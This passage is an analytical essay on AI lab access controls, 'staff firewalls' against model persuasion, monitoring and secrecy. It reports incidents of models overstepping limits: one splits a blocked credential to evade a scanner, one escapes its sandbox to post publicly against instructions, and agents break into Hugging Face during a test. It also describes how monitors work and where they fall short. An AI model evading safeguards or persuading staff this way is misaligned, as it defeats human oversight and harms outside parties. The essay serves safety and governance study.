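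Lemoine's behaviour is hard to judge from the outside. He called for experiments on LaMDA's possible cognition, a reasonable request from a researcher. Prater (2022) reported in *Google's AI chatbot* that Lemoine also publicly criticised the system as racist and biased, so he was not simply its advocate. He wasn't the only insider to wonder about machine consciousness. A few months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had suggested on Twitter that the large language models of the day "may be slightly conscious", and he kept his job.

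An employer can also use the idea of compromise to dismiss complaints. An evaluator who says the company is mistreating its AI, or ignoring evidence about it, may be commercially inconvenient, and nobody can disprove the accusation that the AI manipulated the evaluator. Lemoine's complaint about religious discrimination had nothing to do with whether LaMDA could feel, but a company in Google's position could easily dismiss it along with his claims about LaMDA's feelings. Staff therefore need to be able to complain to someone who has no stake in the AI's release and no power over their careers.

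When a staff member who talks to the AI argues that a restriction is useless, someone has to consider their reasons to find out whether they are right, and those reasons may reflect the AI's influence. The organisation can reduce this exposure by asking the staff member for a test instead of an argument. The staff member could say what would happen without the restriction and what result would prove them wrong. People who have never talked to the AI could then run the test in a sealed copy of the system and learn whether the prediction was correct without hearing the reasons behind it. A compromised staff member might propose a test that the AI is sure to pass, so the testers should add some of their own.

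Some claims cannot be tested this way. No agreed experiment could have shown whether LaMDA was sentient, so Google had to rely on argument and expert opinion. In such a case, the organisation can have someone without release authority hear the full argument, and keep the restriction in place while that person considers it. If the advocate is right, this delays lifting the restriction.

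## What AI companies do now, and what restriction costs

Before releasing a new model, AI companies mostly limit what it can reach and the conditions under which employees may run it. They say little about which employees may talk to it, and far more people do so than the short list proposed by advocates of staff firewalls would allow.

### Who uses a model before its release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored internal use. The model then got around restrictions that earlier models had stopped at. On one task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

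In another case, OpenAI had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment it ran in, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by an Anthropic model. Restrictions on staff therefore can't prevent an agent that can get onto the internet from influencing outsiders directly.

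OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on these failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It does not say how many employees had access or how it chose them.

OpenAI was stricter with Astra, a later model that is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company announced isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new standards. These rules cover where and how Astra may run, but not who may read its output.

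Anthropic also uses its models before releasing them. The charts in its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) mark "internal access" to a model called Mythos Preview as a separate stage before release. In March, the company polled 130 employees from across its research teams about how much more they produced with that model, so the group with access was evidently not small.

Outsiders can also affect who has access to a company's models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

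| Case | What the restriction did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Stopped internal use, then allowed limited use again | The model got around technical restrictions |
| Astra during development | Allowed work only in environments that met new security rules | Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks |
| Astra's advanced cyber features | Gave them to a small group of testers first | Attackers could misuse them |
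| Anthropic's two newest models | Excluded foreign nationals | National security, without further detail |

### Persuasion is not among the reasons

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two dangers the safeguards have to cover: malicious people using the model for cyberattacks, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the same two aims. If Astra talked an engineer into relaxing a restriction, that would not clearly fall under either danger, because the engineer is not an attacker and may be authorised to make the change.

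OpenAI's monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A monitor might count an argument against a restriction as an attempt to defeat that restriction. But the monitors examine the model's actions and reasoning, not how a conversation has affected the person reading it.

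AI companies' safety frameworks treat persuasion inconsistently. A safety framework lists the abilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, but removed it from the tracked categories in April 2025. When OpenAI described the framework's purpose in August 2026, it named biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

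Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists the areas assessed under that policy as chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. Persuasive ability is not a separate area. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, so the misalignment tests might still catch a model that manipulates people to get its way.

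Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The manipulation studies by Akbulut and colleagues come from the same company. But the new category covers people misusing a model to manipulate others on a large scale, and is meant to protect the public rather than the company's own evaluators.

None of the three companies is publicly known to restrict who may talk to a model on the grounds that it might persuade the people it talks to. They may have such rules privately, and they would have some reason not to publicize them.

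The companies' priorities fit the evidence so far. In the serious incidents of 2026, agents acted directly on computers rather than persuading employees. A model that can find a hole in its sandbox within an hour has little need for human help. If companies get better at closing those holes, persuading someone may become the easier way out, and current safeguards do little to prevent that.

For example, when OpenAI's monitor for long-running models stops a session, it alerts the user, who can resume the work if they decide the alarm was false. This is sensible when engineers are busy and the monitor is prone to false alarms. But it leaves the decision to the person who has been working with the model all day and most wants the task finished, whereas a staff firewall would give it to someone else.

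The monitoring that OpenAI described in August is closer to a firewall. An alert about a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An AI that wanted to continue would have to convince people it had not been working with, within that time.

### Contact across a whole workforce

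Almost everybody at Anthropic talks to the AI as part of their job, whereas the proposal for model whisperers assumes that this is specialised work. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its most capable models extensively in-house for research and engineering.

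In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of its research AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates with people in more than 90 percent of the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

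Since reviewing an AI's code counts as contact, most of Anthropic's technical staff are probably AI-facing. The whisperer rules also couldn't handle contact on anything like this scale. If each of 30,000 agents sent a person one message a day, and nobody could exchange more than 60 messages a day, the company would need 500 people to receive them, or 1,000 if they worked in pairs.

A firewall also needs people on the other side who have had no contact with the AI, and they are hard to find if everyone works with the AI. A director who uses only last year's model has had no contact with the new one, which helps. But if last year's model helped build the new one and wrote some of the tests, the director is less independent than they appear.

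Heavy AI use may also reduce contact between colleagues. One employee told Anthropic that work used to run on small favours, such as helping someone get a program working. Claude does these things faster, the employee said, but "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration". This is one person's impression, but if it is common, staff have fewer of the casual conversations in which a colleague might notice that someone's opinions have changed.

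A short list could still work for the first few weeks of a model's life, and the whisperer proposal asks for little more than that. Everyone else would keep using the previous model. The median respondent in Anthropic's poll estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. But the amount of work lost by waiting depends on the gap between the old model and the new one. If the old model tripled people's output and the new one quadrupled it, a four-week wait would lose them the equivalent of one week's work with the new model.

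That is a substantial sacrifice for a company racing its competitors, but not an absurd one. The harder problem is that the company would give the model its first serious work without most of the people who could judge that work.

### What OpenAI paid for its restrictions

OpenAI's response to a security incident in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how much research a company will interrupt for safety. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and reviewed the affected projects one at a time to decide which could resume.

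OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and says that many Astra projects were still waiting in mid-August because nobody had moved them to the new environments.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

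Restrictions also hinder safety research, because the people who study a dangerous model need access to it. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to the new environments first, which reduced the delay but did not eliminate it. A staff firewall has the same problem because it limits access to the long conversations and full transcripts that researchers need to learn why a model behaves deceptively.

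False alarms are another drawback of restriction. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems and tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI accepted these burdens even though they were much greater than those of keeping a few people apart for a month. This counts against the claim that competition makes every burdensome safeguard impossible. But OpenAI acted after an embarrassing break-in that showed which safeguards were missing. Nobody has had a comparable incident involving persuasion, so a company would have to pay for a staff firewall on the basis of an argument alone, and might never learn whether it had helped.

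### Fewer people to notice

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every use of models with tools. The agents broke out during a cybersecurity evaluation, which OpenAI seems to have monitored too little.

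With the long-running model, by contrast, OpenAI found the problems, which its standard tests had missed, because people were using the model for real work. This is a strong argument against making the group of users too small, because a small group may not run enough sessions for a rare failure to appear.

When fewer people use an AI, they are less likely to encounter a rare dangerous habit. Suppose such a habit appears in one of every 1,000 sessions. Five people who each run four sessions a day will complete 200 sessions in ten working days, and the chance that the habit appears at least once is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 percent. Five hundred people working at the same rate will complete 2,000 sessions on the first day, which gives a chance of about 86 percent.

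Someone also has to recognise the habit when it appears, and the larger group has less of an advantage at this. Five hundred people may each dismiss one odd reply that a pair of trained evaluators might investigate. The larger group also spends a hundred times as many hours in contact with the AI each day.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted many independent people to read an oracle's answers, because that makes a mistake or a trick more likely to be caught. A staff firewall instead keeps the number of readers as small as possible. Each additional reader might notice the AI's influence, but might also succumb to it. More readers are better if the AI's manipulation is clumsy, but if it is good enough to convince most of them, adding readers mainly increases the number of people manipulated.

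Automated review partly gets around this. According to Mint, a monitor at Anthropic checks every agent's action before it takes effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000 during August. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

Reading all the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take more than 16,000 hours a week, which would require over 400 full-time readers, all of them AI-facing. Reading fifty takes little more than one working day. The automated system therefore greatly limits human exposure, though Anthropic presumably built it to save labour.

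The drawback is that people now see only the transcripts that the software flags. Automated review is useful, but it misses a good deal. Anthropic estimated that having Claude review every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. A reviewer from the same family as the model it reviews may also accept the same bad arguments. If people also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, the company could estimate how much the software misses.

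Outside evaluators can serve as independent readers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It later updated its review and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of its internal risk teams. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Meta's chief executive has also said companies should rely on independent evaluators.

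The whisperer rules' ban on outside personnel would keep all these people from talking to a new model. A better compromise would let outsiders design tests and read selected transcripts, with no authority over the model's release. They would be AI-facing and would eventually leave, so the company would lose some control over where the AI's influence spreads, but it would gain readers whose careers don't depend on what they conclude.

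### Power for the few who have access

A very capable model also gives power to the people who can use it. Anthropic says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and imagines that it could one day do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. These are rough claims from a company that sells AI models. If the future ratios held, five people with sole access could do the work of 500 to 5,000.

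A staff firewall denies those five people the power to release the AI, but they can still use its answers. A model like Astra can find security flaws that nobody else knows about. Someone at the terminal could ask for such a flaw, remember it, and use or sell it. Working in pairs and keeping full records makes this harder, as long as someone outside the pair reads the records.

The people who choose the five are a greater worry. A chief executive who never talks to the AI can decide who does, what they ask and who sees the answers. If the chief executive wanted to use the model against a competitor or a political opponent, a small, loyal team isolated from the rest of the company would make this easier. The isolation is meant to stop the AI's influence from spreading, but it would also stop news of the misuse from getting out. In an ordinary company, such a plan would involve dozens of employees,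 any of whom might object or tell a journalist.

Governments, like companies, can use such a list. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the national security concerns behind the June order as undefined, so outsiders could not judge whether the exclusion was justified. It also cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. Whether or not either decision was right, a few officials and engineers can control how a powerful model is used while the public knows almost nothing about it.

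The organisation can reduce this danger by applying separation of duties to its leaders too. For example, one body could choose the AI-facing staff, another could approve what they work on, and an outside auditor could inspect the records of both. Staff would need a way to report misuse without going through their managers. These measures limit leaders' power, but they make the firewall slower and give up some isolation because more people know what is going on.

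### The dispute over secrecy

Isolating the staff who talk to an AI is easier if nobody outside the company knows the model exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against such secrecy in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

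The safety argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot point out mistakes in work they don't know about. A company under pressure may convince itself that its model is safe, and the few employees who disagree have nobody else to ask. The ethical argument is that an escaped or misused model could harm anyone, so people outside the company should have some say in whether the model is built.

Secrecy can also mislead outsiders about how fast AI is progressing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an observer who points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can see the recent acceleration only if they include those models. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to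 3 times. A government that looked only at released models might think it had more time to prepare than it does.

Openness can bring useful criticism quickly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published internal figures for how well its models predict text. It acknowledged that this would help competitors but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI had measured it. Other possible problems included a change in how the models divide text into pieces. These objections may be wrong, but nobody outside the company could have raised them if the figures had stayed secret. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and remarked that it had shared more than Anthropic.

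Anthropic's August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the company disclosed much that it did not have to. He found the report reassuring on the whole, provided that the company had not left out the worst parts, which readers of a voluntary report can't check.

The case for secrecy is strongest when publication would directly help someone do harm. A company should not publish a model's weights or reveal a security flaw that hasn't been fixed. Details of a confined AI's restrictions could help a thief get in. They could also end up in the training data of the next AI, which could use them to look for weaknesses. The names of the staff who talk to the AI would be useful to foreign spies.

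The claim that secrecy slows down a dangerous race is harder to assess. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a genuine safety reason if faster progress is dangerous, but a company protecting a commercial advantage would say the same thing. Without the redacted evidence, readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

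METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This is better than leaving the redactions undisclosed, because readers know how much they are taking on trust. They are in much the same position as a board that receives a report from AI-facing staff, except that METR's evaluators do not work for the company.

A company with a staff firewall could be fairly open about it without revealing what the AI writes. It could publish how many people talk to the model and for how many hours in total, how many have lost that role and why, and who outside the company has inspected the records. Competitors would learn little from this, but outsiders could at least tell whether five people or 500 had tested a model, and whether anyone independent had checked their work.
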